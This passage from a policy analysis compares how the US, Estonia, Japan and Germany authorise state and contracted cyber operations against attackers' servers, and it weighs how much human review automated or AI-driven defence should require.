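The January 2023 version of the directive was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

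The order requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure their AI is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting the law and civil liberties. The White House also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The order does not decide whether the weapons directive will continue to exempt cyber tools, but the governance policy could affect them even if it does.

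Another clause requires the government to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had taken what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The clause has a sound military purpose, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a defence during an attack. But it also removes an outside check, so the military's own controls have to be good enough.

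Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, concerned about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would limit those risks if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

Others want the update to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can currently agree on this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, it would have to decide where such software ends and an exempt cyberspace capability begins. For example, a program that finds a radar station, chooses whether to attack it with a missile or malware, and then launches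 the attack could count as either.

### Private companies acting on written orders

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 August 2026, gives civilian law enforcement its own new route to operations abroad. It requires the National Coordination Center, a federal body for fighting organised crime, to set up a programme in which vetted American companies spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign cybercriminals' systems. The companies would act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. A company that broke into a criminal's server on its own initiative would still risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

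If the hospital supplier were American, it could hire one of these companies and pass on the address of the intruder's server. The company would then draft a proposal for an operation. Federal officials would check that the target was a foreign criminal group and that no other agency was already working on the same server. The Justice Department would review whether the operation needed court permission. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, would review the proposal. The company could not act until it had written approval and instructions.

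The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If the company found that it had entered the accountancy firm's hijacked server by mistake, and the firm was American, the company would have to stop at once, limit its use of any data it had collected and tell the centre.

Officials must approve each operation, so in this respect the programme is stricter than the Canadian and British systems, where a single authorisation can cover a whole class of operations for months. But these officials are less senior than the ministers who sign authorisations in Canada and Britain, and the memorandum does not require, as Canada does, that other means could not reasonably achieve the objective. The programme therefore falls short of Herpig's proposed norms, which would make intrusion a last resort and require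 approval from the top of government for action abroad.

Attribution is another weak point. Officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This prevents criminals from escaping action on a mere suspicion of government ties, but it also favours going ahead when intelligence is thin. An American company could therefore attack a foreign state's hackers, believing they were ordinary thieves.

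The memorandum does not specify how much a single proposal may cover, or whether a company may let an AI agent choose its own steps once it has approval. As with Canadian authorisations, a broadly worded approval would leave many more decisions to the company or its agent. The directors had until 11 October to write detailed procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concluded in August that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". A panel that month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), also had the ethics of deputising companies among its topics. Another problem is who pays when such an operation goes wrong, although the government may require each company to put up a bond of at least $1 million.

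The White House argues that companies offer scale, speed and capacity that the government has failed to use. It stresses in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that the government will keep direction and control. Whether companies speed up operations depends on what is causing delays now. Companies can supply skilled operators if the government has too few, but if the delays come from legal review and checking with other agencies, more proposals will only add to the backlog.

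The memorandum also tells the centre to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. Software could reasonably check whether two agencies are pursuing the same server, or whether an address belongs to an American. It could also summarise proposals for the directors, who might then approve operations based only on an AI summary of what a company said about the target. A company with paying clients has a commercial reason to propose as many operations as it can, so the directors would need time to read more than the summary.

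## Estonia and Japan: two ways to authorise action before an attack succeeds

In the American programme for private companies, federal officials must approve each operation in writing. Japanese law now lets the police and armed forces break into servers used for attacks, but an independent commission must normally agree first. In Estonia, a group of officials, executives and academics proposes a different order for action inside the country. The law would set conditions in advance, software would contain minor incidents by itself, and courts could review the results afterwards.

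### The Estonian proposal

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out six policies for countries that face more attacks than they can handle. Its ten authors include the head of Estonia's Information System Authority and two senior officials from the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, which hosts the paper on its website. Others work for banks, a university and the software company Nortal, whose head of public-sector business is the lead author. The paper has influential backers, but it creates no legal powers and is not Estonia's official cyber strategy.

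Under the fourth policy, "Defend at machine speed, lawfully", AI would sort alerts, connect weak signals from different sectors and predict which software flaws attackers are likely to use against the country. It would also contain "low-consequence incidents without waiting for a human in the loop", as long as it followed pre-set rules. This wording would still allow a human "on the loop", who supervises the AI and can step in.

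The proposal sets several conditions for acting this fast. The law would grant the power in advance, for specific situations, and courts could review its use afterwards through an expedited procedure. The power would cover only systems inside the country's jurisdiction, and coalitions of states would handle action across borders. Data protection law would apply in full. Defenders would also have to rehearse using the powers in joint exercises, so that they do not have to improvise during the first real crisis.

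The paper proposes using a contract, on the same terms, where one could achieve the same containment. If the hospital supplier were Estonian, for example, its contract with a security company could allow software to suspend the warehouse manager's account without a new law. The statutory power would matter more for the accountancy firm, which has made no such agreement.

The paper does not identify "the defender" who would hold this power. It could be the national response team, a regulator or the operator of the system under attack. This matters because most companies are already allowed to isolate their own laptops. A government agency that isolates a company's server is changing someone else's system, which in Australia requires the agreement of three ministers.

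### What "low-consequence" could mean

The biggest gap is that the paper neither defines "low-consequence" nor gives an example. It warns that "a false positive isolates a hospital or freezes a payment rail". It also describes blocking and taking services offline as acts of public authority, which must be lawful, reversible and explainable, and treats this requirement as a limit on what AI can do for defenders. A definition could start by excluding any action that staff cannot quickly undo. But an action that is easy to reverse can still do serious harm in the meantime, as the supplier's ordering server shows.

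More usefully, Raieste and colleagues sort a country's systems into three tiers. The top tier, the "Minimum Viable State", contains functions the country cannot lose for even an hour, such as core payment systems and emergency lines. The second contains services that can run in a reduced form for hours or days, and the third contains the rest of the economy. A government could let AI isolate machines in the third tier but require a person's approval in the first.

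The hospital supplier would be a problem for this scheme too. As a medium-sized company, it would probably fall into the third tier, even though hospitals in the first depend on its ordering server. Under the scheme, the state would keep a register of what each top-tier function depends on, along with a live map of the country's digital systems and their owners. If the supplier were in the register, the software could find out that forty hospitals were waiting for deliveries, which the supplier's own head of security might not have considered when writing a containment rule. This would be better than leaving each organisation to guess, but it would take a great deal of work. The map would also be protected as a top-tier system because it would be so useful to an intruder.

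The consequences of disabling a system also depend on what people can use instead. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. The same suspension could paralyse a country with only one kind of digital identity. A list of permitted actions therefore cannot establish which ones are low-consequence unless somebody has also tested the alternatives.

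Court review also has a gap, because it happens only if somebody brings a case. The paper proposes that public bodies and essential operators disclose material incidents within 24 hours, but a low-consequence incident might not count as material. If the accountancy firm's server lost its connection for one night, the owners might blame their internet provider and never learn that a government program had cut it off. The paper does not propose a duty to tell them.

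The paper does call for outside inspectors with a legal right to examine every defensive tool that affects citizens and the power to recommend its suspension. Inspections could catch more mistakes than lawsuits would, because an inspector could examine thousands of automatic decisions and notice that a rule keeps cutting off the same kind of harmless server, whereas a judge would usually see one complaint.

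Under the paper's proposal, a public authority would stay in charge of the most serious decisions. The cyber regulator could suspend an unsafe critical service or force it onto a tested fallback, much as an aviation regulator can ground a fleet. The order would be temporary, and a court could review it quickly. But the order is meant for operators that ignore security standards, so it does not settle who should decide when an intruder is already inside an important system.

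### Who may enter a server under Japanese law

Japan's parliament passed two acts on active cyber defence on 16 May 2025. The National Cybersecurity Office explains them in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). Act No. 42 deals mainly with reporting by infrastructure operators and the use of communications data. Act No. 43 amends existing laws, including those governing the police and the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's armed forces), so that both can enter and "neutralise" computers used in attacks.

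The main reason for reaching abroad is that most attacks appear to come from there. In 2024, 99.4% of the attack-related data packets that Japan's police observed came from foreign internet addresses. The office points out that even when an attack seems to come from a hijacked machine in Japan, tracing it back usually leads to another one abroad.

Only police officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has designated for their knowledge and ability may use the police power. They must have found traffic or a program that they know or suspect an attacker is using. The need to act must also be urgent because serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property is otherwise likely. An officer can then order the administrator of the computer involved to deal with the threat, or deal with it directly over the network.

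The office describes a direct operation in three steps. The officer first logs in to the server remotely, for instance by exploiting a weakness in it. A weakness that an attacker used to hijack the server may still be open. The officer then checks which programs are installed and running. Finally, the officer stops or deletes the attack programs, or changes the settings so the attacker can no longer connect.

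The new article also gives the computer's owner some protection. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's text of the bill that became Act No. 43 of 2025, officers must not needlessly disrupt legitimate business. After acting directly, they must tell the administrator without delay, unless they cannot locate the administrator or doing so would hinder efforts to prevent the harm. The accountancy firm would therefore normally be told that the police had accessed its server. The Estonian paper contains no such guarantee.

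If officers have no good reason to believe that a computer is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency itself may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. Japan therefore requires the more cautious procedure when the location is unknown, whereas the American memorandum favours going ahead when intelligence about a group's government ties is thin.

Japan's armed forces have a narrower role. The prime minister can order them to act when a highly organised attack from abroad threatens an important computer and their special skills or information are indispensable. The attack must threaten disruption that would gravely damage national security and could not easily be repaired. The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must also request or agree to the forces' involvement, and the forces then work jointly with the police. The Ministry of Defense,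 in *なぜ、自衛隊がアクセス・無害化措置を行うの？* (2025), gives the example of attackers who can hide in a system for a long time and use previously unknown weaknesses. Under separate provisions, the forces can protect their own computers and, if the United States asks, those of American forces in Japan.

The two powers would apply differently to the hospital supplier. Health care is not among the 15 infrastructure sectors covered by Act No. 42, so the supplier would probably have no duty to report the intrusion, and its ordering server might not count as an important computer. If it did not, the armed forces would have no power to defend it under the prime minister's order. The danger to dialysis patients would still be enough for the police to act.

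### Ministers, the commission and the urgent exception

Before Japan's police or armed forces act on a server abroad, the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, deliberates on a response policy. The council adopted this procedure in December 2025 in *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*. A policy would typically cover a whole campaign, meaning repeated attacks by one group on particular organisations with the same methods or equipment. For a server in Japan, the council deliberates only if officials judge that national security is at stake.

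The Cabinet Secretariat then divides the work between the police and the armed forces. The foreign minister checks whether international law permits the action, and the independent commission decides whether to approve it. The head of the National Police Agency or the defence minister commands the operation. As in Canada, ministers can consider a class of actions together. But Japan's commission reviews each measure, while Canada's independent commissioner has no say over operations abroad.

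The commission has a chair and four other members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. It approves a request if it finds that it meets the legal conditions. A request involving a foreign computer must include the result of the consultation with the foreign minister. The commission must also report to parliament on how many approvals the police and armed forces sought, how many they received and how often they acted without approval. The lower house added these details to the bill.

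The exception applies when there are special grounds for believing there is no time to get approval. The Cabinet Secretariat's text gives the example of a computer that is already sending harmful traffic to an important computer and seriously impairing it, or threatening to do so. The officer must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission checks whether the action was proper and, where necessary, recommends measures to the head of the police force concerned. The commission cannot reverse the deletion of a program, and its recommendation has less force than refusing approval beforehand would have had.

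It is hard to predict how often the police will need this exception. Every operation must already be urgent, so the exception requires more than urgency, but an attack in progress will often meet that higher standard. If the police mostly act after attacks have started, review afterwards could become the normal procedure. Operations that stop an intruder who is still preparing an attack should leave the commission more time to review them first. The figures that go to parliament will show which kind of operation is more common.

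Even in the exceptional case, the officer must consult the foreign minister before acting abroad and must act under a senior official's command. These requirements, like those in Canada and Britain, make it hard to use an AI agent that chooses its own targets.

### Legal doubts about action abroad

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office accepts that an operation approved in Tokyo might still violate another country's sovereignty if it involves entering a computer there. In that case, the office would rely on principles such as "necessity", which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Necessity applies only if, among other conditions, the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country.

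The earlier the police intervene to stop an attack, the harder it is to meet these conditions by showing that the danger was imminent and that alternatives, such as blocking the server or asking its hosting company to turn it off, would not have worked. An automated rule could check whether a server had sent malicious traffic, but it could hardly establish that Japan had no alternative.

In *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, Yamaguchi (2025), a researcher at the defence ministry's policy institute, is more optimistic about the legal position and notes that states disagree about which cyber operations breach sovereignty. Japan could in some cases justify its action as necessity or as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful response to another state's unlawful act. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graduated plans for different attacks, testing tools beforehand to keep their effects within intended limits,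 and publishing some information so that Japan can defend its actions internationally. Preparing plans and testing tools would also speed up approval, because officials could examine most of the plan before an attack.

### What is in force

Japan introduced the system in stages. It reorganised its central cyber security bodies in July 2025 and set up the commission on 1 April 2026. Infrastructure operators' duty to report incidents and the power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026. The power to collect communications data does not have to take effect until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

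For about a year, then, the police and armed forces have the power to disable hostile servers but lack one of the main tools meant to find them. They can still use operators' incident reports and information from foreign governments. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, expects the main practical difficulty will be combining clues from different organisations quickly enough. If that is right, shortening the approval process would help less than getting better information to the people who request approval.

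Japan's government has presented the new power as an important step. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) reports that one senior figure in the administration compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026) reports that at the end of October, after a rise in attacks, the government announced that it wanted to disable the computers responsible. The announcement does not show that the police or armed forces had already entered a server.

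### Automation as a protection for privacy

The Japanese government plans to find hostile servers by collecting internet traffic that passes through telecoms companies' equipment. The constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, so Act No. 42 requires software to filter the traffic before any official can analyse it. Putting a human in the loop at the filtering stage would compromise that secrecy, because the person would have to read other people's messages.

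The government can obtain the traffic if an infrastructure operator agrees to share its communications. It can also collect certain foreign-related traffic without consent if the commission approves. This covers traffic entering or leaving Japan and traffic passing through Japan between other countries. The last category is large because many trans-Pacific undersea cables land in Japan.

Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reported concerns that the government would also monitor communications within Japan. The official summary describes a narrower power, under which the government collects foreign-related traffic without consent. When an operator voluntarily shares its communications, the government analyses only those arriving from abroad.

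Once the government has the traffic, software selects technical data that appears to relate to the attack under investigation. If the traffic was collected without consent, the software uses criteria set when the government sought the commission's approval. The software must do this without any person learning what the traffic contains, and must immediately delete everything else. Analysts may examine what remains and pass it to the police or armed forces only after the software has finished.

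The National Cybersecurity Office gives examples of the data that software may select and the content that it must leave out:

| Technical data | Content of the communication |
|---|---|
| time and volume of traffic | text and subject line of an email |
| internet addresses and domain names | contents and names of attachments |
| commands sent to a computer | words spoken in an internet call |
| type of software | text and pictures on a website |

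Email addresses also count as technical data, but the government must process them so that they do not identify anyone. Commands are the hardest to separate from private messages because both can travel in the same part of a data packet, so software may have to scan a message to find a command. The law protects privacy by limiting what people see and what the government keeps, but it does not stop software from examining messages.

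Mistakes by this software are harder to correct than a wrongly closed alert, because the law requires discarded traffic to be deleted immediately, even if it contains evidence of an attack. Keeping that traffic for checking would make the software easier to improve, but would also create a store of private messages that an official could later misuse. Parliament put privacy first, so the commission will have to establish through its continuing inspections, without access to the discarded traffic, whether the software works.

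Even with the text of messages removed, a list of who contacted whom, and when, can identify people and reveal a good deal about them. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* warns that AI is making it harder to separate such data from personal information, and describes the commission's independence and effectiveness as unclear. The commission is formally independent, but its members will need enough technical expertise to notice when a selection rule is too broad.

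### Approval before or review after

The Estonian proposal and the Japanese law differ partly because they deal with different problems. The Estonian proposal is meant to contain small incidents at home, which are too numerous for a commission to consider each one. Japan's law mainly concerns a smaller number of government intrusions into other people's computers, often abroad. A country could sensibly adopt both, with automatic containment for minor incidents and prior approval for breaking into a server.

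Both approaches could apply to cases like the accountancy firm's hijacked server. Under the Estonian proposal, software might disconnect the server at once if the law classed the incident as low-consequence, and the firm could go to court later. In Japan, the police would need the commission's approval before entering the server, unless there was no time to ask. The Estonian approach is better for a disconnection that lasts only a few hours, because waiting for approval could let the intruder do more damage than the disconnection would. If the step is deleting files, prior approval is worth some delay, because the firm might lose something that a judge could not restore.

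Prior approval has its own weakness, because the commission relies on what the police know and choose to include. It cannot hear from an owner who does not yet know about the operation, and nobody can be sure what damage the operation will do. Judges who review an operation afterwards can hear from both sides and examine the actual damage. Japan provides for a later check by the commission, but the law requires a notification for that purpose only when the police acted without prior approval, even though an approved operation that went wrong may need the check more.

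Japan can try to disable the foreign server that controls the attack, at the risk of a dispute with the country that hosts it. Estonian defenders could use the proposed power to disconnect hijacked machines in Estonia, but they would need help from other countries to stop the attacker from renting out the server's services or using it against someone else.

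## Germany: the argument for automatic countermeasures without human review

The Estonian paper proposes letting software contain minor domestic incidents under rules set in advance. In July 2026 Germany's interior ministry circulated a draft law that went much further. It would have allowed the BND, the foreign intelligence service, to let AI decide whether a cyberattack was under way, choose a response and carry it out. The ministry reportedly argued that human review adds no relevant quality assurance and dangerously delays defence.

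The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the intelligence reform on 13 November 2026. A separate cybersecurity bill would give new powers to the federal police forces and to the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office. Both reforms allow the state to disrupt attackers' systems, but they involve different agencies and checks.

### What the cybersecurity bill would let the police do

The government sent the cybersecurity bill to the Bundestag on 22 June. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) argues that organisations cannot protect themselves from large attacks only by securing their own systems, so the authorities must be able to stop the attacks. The upper house gave its opinion on 10 July. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) asks for a check on whether the total burden on companies is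 reasonable. The government puts that burden at about €10 million a year, plus €4.4 million at the start. It is unclear whether the Bundestag has voted on the bill, so its powers are best treated as proposals.

The Federal Police, who guard borders, railways and airports, would get three powers against systems that are the source of an attack. In the accountancy firm's case, they could forbid the firm to run its hijacked server. They could also restrict or stop the server's harmful traffic, or redirect it to an address of their choice and record it. Finally, they could enter the server and read, delete or change data connected with the attack, including malware, log files and stolen documents. They could use the last two powers without the firm's knowledge, and all three even if innocent third parties were unavoidably affected.

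The Federal Police could order internet providers to help and forbid them to tell the firm what had happened. A court would have to approve keeping the ban on disclosure in place for more than 12 months after the operation. Anyone who disobeyed an order to switch off a system or redirect traffic could be fined up to €500,000.

The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) would get the same kinds of powers. It would also become responsible for defending against attacks that target federal authorities, affect Germany's international standing or defence, or are too serious for Germany to stop without other countries' help. The government expects the BKA to need 264 more staff for this work and the Federal Police to need 90, so it does not seem to expect software to do most of it.

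### When the police would need a judge

The bill requires a court order for only one kind of operation by the Federal Police, as the table shows.

| Measure | Who could order it | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the use of a system | Federal Police | not required |
| Redirect, record, restrict or stop traffic | Federal Police | not required |
| Read, delete or change data in a system that is not private | Federal Police | not required |
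| Enter a private system without consent in a way that allows data collection | a court, at the request of a senior Federal Police official | required, but can follow within three days in urgent cases |
| Redirect or stop traffic through providers | BSI | not required |
| Change where a domain name leads | BSI | not required |

Whether the Federal Police need a judge's approval to enter a system secretly therefore depends on whether it is "private". Under the bill, a system is private if somebody uses it privately as their own and its data could reveal essential parts of that person's life. A family's laptop would qualify, but the accountants' office server probably would not. The police could then enter the server secretly without asking a judge, whereas the FBI obtained a warrant before removing web shells from American companies' mail servers.

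Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings constitutional cases, criticised a very similar definition in the July intelligence draft as too narrow. Görlitz (2026) points out in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* that the Federal Constitutional Court protects people's control over the systems they use as their own, and that the purpose of the use is not decisive. An accountant's work computer, for example, can reveal a good deal about the accountant. The same objection applies to the police bill.

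The bill sets a higher threshold for private systems: an urgent danger to the state, to essential institutions, to the computers of a large number of people, or to someone's life, health or freedom. The danger to dialysis patients would be enough. The court's order must specify the system and the type, extent and end date of the operation. As in Canada, Britain and Japan, the rules make it hard to use an AI agent that chooses its own targets.

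In urgent cases, the official who would otherwise apply to the court can issue the order alone. The police must then seek the court's decision without delay, and the order lapses if the court does not confirm it within three days. This is a useful limit on a long operation, but it does not help much if the police delete a file in the first minute. The bill also requires the police, as far as technically possible, to limit their intrusion to data connected with the attack and to undo their changes afterwards. They need not undo a change if doing so would defeat the purpose of the operation, so they would be unlikely to restore deleted malware.

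### One order and a changing list

The BSI's new powers are less intrusive but easier to automate. It can already order telecoms companies to redirect harmful traffic. Under the bill, it could attach a list of domain names and internet addresses to such an order and update the list as the source of the attack moved. If the hospital supplier's intruder switched to a new address, the BSI could add that address without issuing a new order.

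The order is a form of advance authorisation. A BSI official decides which attack it covers, and software could in principle keep the list of servers to block up to date. If the attacker has moved to another hijacked server, blocking that server also affects its owner.

The BSI could also order the companies that manage domain names to change where a name leads. An objection or a lawsuit would not suspend the order, but the BSI would have to end the measure once the danger had passed.

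The bill would give ordinary internet users a voluntary filter. The BSI would publish information about dangerous domains, and larger providers of the service that turns domain names into addresses would have to offer customers protection based on it. The owner of a listed domain could complain, and the BSI would have to review the complaint and report the result. Australia's plan for upstream blocking does not yet include such a procedure.

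### What the Bundestag passed in November

The interior ministry published its 707-page draft of the intelligence reform on 3 July 2026, and outside organisations had ten days to comment. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that this was too short for a proper consultation. The cabinet adopted its version on 12 August, and the Bundestag passed the reform three months later. The new powers apply from 2027, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Darf der BND bald Cyberangriffe durchführen?* (2026).

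The reform replaces the laws governing the BND and the BfV, the domestic intelligence service. Until now, the two services have mainly gathered information and left others to act on it. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists blocking data streams, disabling servers and secretly entering homes among the new powers.

Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior official, analysed the BND's part of the July draft at the GFF's request in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026). He explains that the draft allowed "extended" measures, meaning active steps to avert or limit a danger. The service first had to establish that a foreign power's sustained and deliberate actions were endangering especially important interests. The BND's president then had to issue a basic order specifying the type and extent of the measures. The measures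 could target only a foreign power and could not deliberately target anyone's life or health, although the draft did not rule out deaths as a side effect.

According to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, the cabinet's version also requires the BND to get approval from the Independent Control Council, which oversees the intelligence services, before disabling the infrastructure of state-linked hackers or sabotaging weapons facilities. The threat must also reach a specified level. The BND may separately counter immediate threats that it discovers during its operations.

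### The case for leaving out the human

The provision on AI belongs to the "active cyber measures", or hackbacks, which Schantz discusses separately from the extended measures. According to Schantz's summary, the July draft allowed the BND to let an AI decide whether a cyberattack exists, decide whether and how to respond, and carry out the response, without requiring anyone to review the particular case first.

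Automatic countermeasures without human review would give machines a much broader role than Canada gives its sensors or the Estonian paper proposes for minor incidents, and that role would extend to computers abroad.

The argument attributed to the ministry combines the claim that human review takes too long with the claim that it catches no mistakes. The second claim is the more surprising and also the more important. If it is true, even a short delay for review is wasted. But if review does catch serious mistakes, the government has to decide how many to accept in return for a faster response.

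The argument against human review is most plausible for execution. Once someone has decided to block a particular connection, having a person type the command adds little and risks a typing error. The argument is also plausible for some detection. If a server is sending a million requests a second to a hospital, an analyst looking at the same graph as the software will probably reach the same conclusion.

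The claim is much weaker for deciding whether and how to respond. Suppose the BND's software traced the attack on the hospital supplier to a rented server abroad. As with American operations, an official might know of diplomatic or intelligence reasons to leave the server alone that would not appear in the traffic. Engineers could give the AI some of this information, but they would have to know beforehand what might matter, and intelligence services are often reluctant to put such secrets into one system.

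Attribution raises a similar problem, because judging whether a foreign power controls the server may depend on human sources, past cases and the attacker's likely motives.

A reviewer with too many cases may not improve decisions, as the Australian warning about oversight fatigue implies, but the government could give reviewers fewer cases and independent information. The ministry's argument works only if no practical form of review would improve decisions, and evidence can partly settle how much review would help.

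The government's own cybersecurity bill gives people a role in checking software. To protect privacy, it normally requires the BSI to analyse stored records of federal network traffic using only software. But before the BSI stores the records, its staff may process them by hand to make sure the automatic analysis works without errors. Staff check the system as a whole, not each result, so this does not directly contradict the ministry's argument, but it does show that the government expects people to find faults the software has missed.

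Under the police bill, a senior official can also give the order in an emergency, and the court reviews it afterwards. This is faster than getting a judge's approval first and still involves a person. The BND could use a similar procedure, with an officer on duty at all hours. It would be too slow for a response needed within seconds, but fast enough for many operations against a server that an attacker has been using for days.

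It is not clear whether the AI provision and the ministry's reasoning survived unchanged in the cabinet's version and the adopted law. In a statement calling on the Bundestag to strengthen the reform, the internet industry association eco warned about technical systems that could prepare "or even trigger" state interventions. The legal scholars Johannes Buchheim and Paul Harnisch also criticised the reform's AI powers three days after the vote. These objections show that AI was still an issue when the reform reached parliament, but they do not establish that the law still lets an AI make all three decisions.

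### What the control council can check

If the control council must approve an operation beforehand, the operation cannot be fully automatic. The council could approve a class of responses, such as disabling any server that a named hacker group uses to attack German hospitals, and let software act within that class. Its control would then depend on how narrowly it defined the class, as ministers' control does in Canada. Or the council could insist on examining each target, which would remove most of the gain in speed.

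Review is harder to require for immediate threats, because the BND's separate power to counter them is meant for cases where it cannot wait long. Automation is also most attractive in these cases. eco objected to letting the service act with independent oversight only afterwards. Japan's commission also reviews urgent police operations too late to prevent damage, but there a person must at least have decided to act.

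Schantz criticised the July draft for letting the council review only the processing of personal data, not the legality of everything the BND does. Under that limit, the council might examine whose emails the BND had read to find a server but have little power to review the damage from disabling it. The approval requirement in the cabinet's version partly meets this objection because it covers the disabling itself.

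The reform would also move most supervision of data protection in the services from the federal data protection commissioner to the council. Görlitz doubts that the council has the technical expertise and staff to take over. Schantz shares the concern about expertise and would open the council to more members from outside the courts and the civil service. To review an automatic hackback, the council would need to know what data the AI had used, which alternatives it had rejected and whether a small change in the data would have produced a different decision. Judges may need an engineer to establish these facts before they can assess whether the hackback was proportionate.

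### Objections to automation

Only some of the German criticism is about automation. Schantz calls the proposed role for AI in hackbacks worrying and finds the draft's general rules on AI analysis surprisingly simple for such a difficult subject. The rules lacked requirements for data quality and training, did not provide for control by the council, and did not address the particular problems of systems that continue to learn. The AI was even supposed to assess how dangerous people or situations were.

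These gaps would matter more if an AI also carried out the response. An analyst can question a poor assessment before anyone acts on it, but if the system acts directly on its own assessment, a fault in its training data can lead it to disable a server.

German politicians have used the term *Zeitenwende*, or "turning point", for the change in the country's security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue that the bill treats the sense of urgency attached to this word as a "magic formula" that releases the state from established requirements for responsible decision-making. On their view, an emergency may justify a faster procedure, but the government must still show that the procedure leads to sound decisions that somebody can answer for.

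They also find it hard to understand why the legislature restrains AI differently in the two services, since they think the BfV should be controlled more strictly than the BND. They may hold this view because the BfV works inside Germany, where its mistakes are more likely to affect residents directly. However, a mistaken hackback by the BND may cause a diplomatic crisis, so the case for controlling the BND less strictly is stronger for AI that analyses information than for AI that attacks servers.

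eco does not reject automation outright. It demands that "responsibilities must remain clear and decisions must be traceable at all times" when systems can trigger interventions. A government could meet part of this demand without a human in the loop, by keeping detailed records and naming the official who answers for the system. It would be harder to say what that official had decided if the AI had chosen both the target and the method.

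### Objections to the powers themselves

Other critics would object to the reform even if a person approved every step. Their main concern is the *Trennungsgebot*, the rule that separates intelligence services from the police. German intelligence services may watch people earlier and on weaker evidence than the police, partly because they cannot then take coercive action themselves. Görlitz argues that a service that takes such action loses its claim to these looser conditions. Schantz makes a similar point about the BND. The Constitutional Court has justified the BND's wide freedom to detect threats early on the grounds that the service lacks powers to follow them up.

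Benamor (2026), in *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, agrees that the new powers are a turning point but sees more room to justify them for the BND, because its work abroad supports Germany's ability to act in foreign and security policy. This gives the service a different kind of legitimacy from a domestic agency's. The distinction is reasonable for an operation against a foreign state's server, but less helpful if the server turns out to be the accountants' machine in Germany, or if people whom the Basic Law protects are using it abroad.

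The criticism of the BfV is harsher. Matthias Bäcker, a professor of public law, objects to its power to take "protective measures". German security laws often test the limits of the constitution, but in *So etwas tut ein Rechtsstaat nicht*, Bäcker (2026) argues that this power undermines basic standards of the rule of law to an unprecedented degree. Requiring human approval would not answer his objection, which is about what the BfV may do to people.

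Timu (2026), in *Vom Aufklären zum Abwehren*, adds that the government has overlooked a problem with letting the BfV itself act against international terrorism, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives this task to the BKA alone. Schantz raises a similar doubt about the BND, because the federal government's power over foreign affairs covers the early detection of dangers from abroad, while averting dangers is mainly a matter for the states. Schantz and Görlitz also ask whether some BND operations should need parliament's consent, as military deployments abroad do. Schantz asks this because the draft's wording could permit physical force, for instance against equipment.

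Giving similar powers to several agencies also creates practical problems. The think tank interface, where Herpig works, points out that the plans for the BND run parallel to those for the BKA and the Federal Police. It wants the government to identify the risks of collateral damage and of intrusion tools spreading before expanding any agency's powers. The Federal Police would have to consult the BSI before redirecting traffic, but Schantz says the July draft left the BSI out of the BND's hackbacks altogether.

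Grünewald (2026), in *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, proposes giving the BKA provisional responsibility for every cyberattack, because it is often impossible to tell straight away whether an attack is a crime, espionage or an act of war. This would make it clearer who should act in the first hours, but the BKA would still need a way to hand over a case quickly once the evidence pointed to a foreign army or intelligence service.

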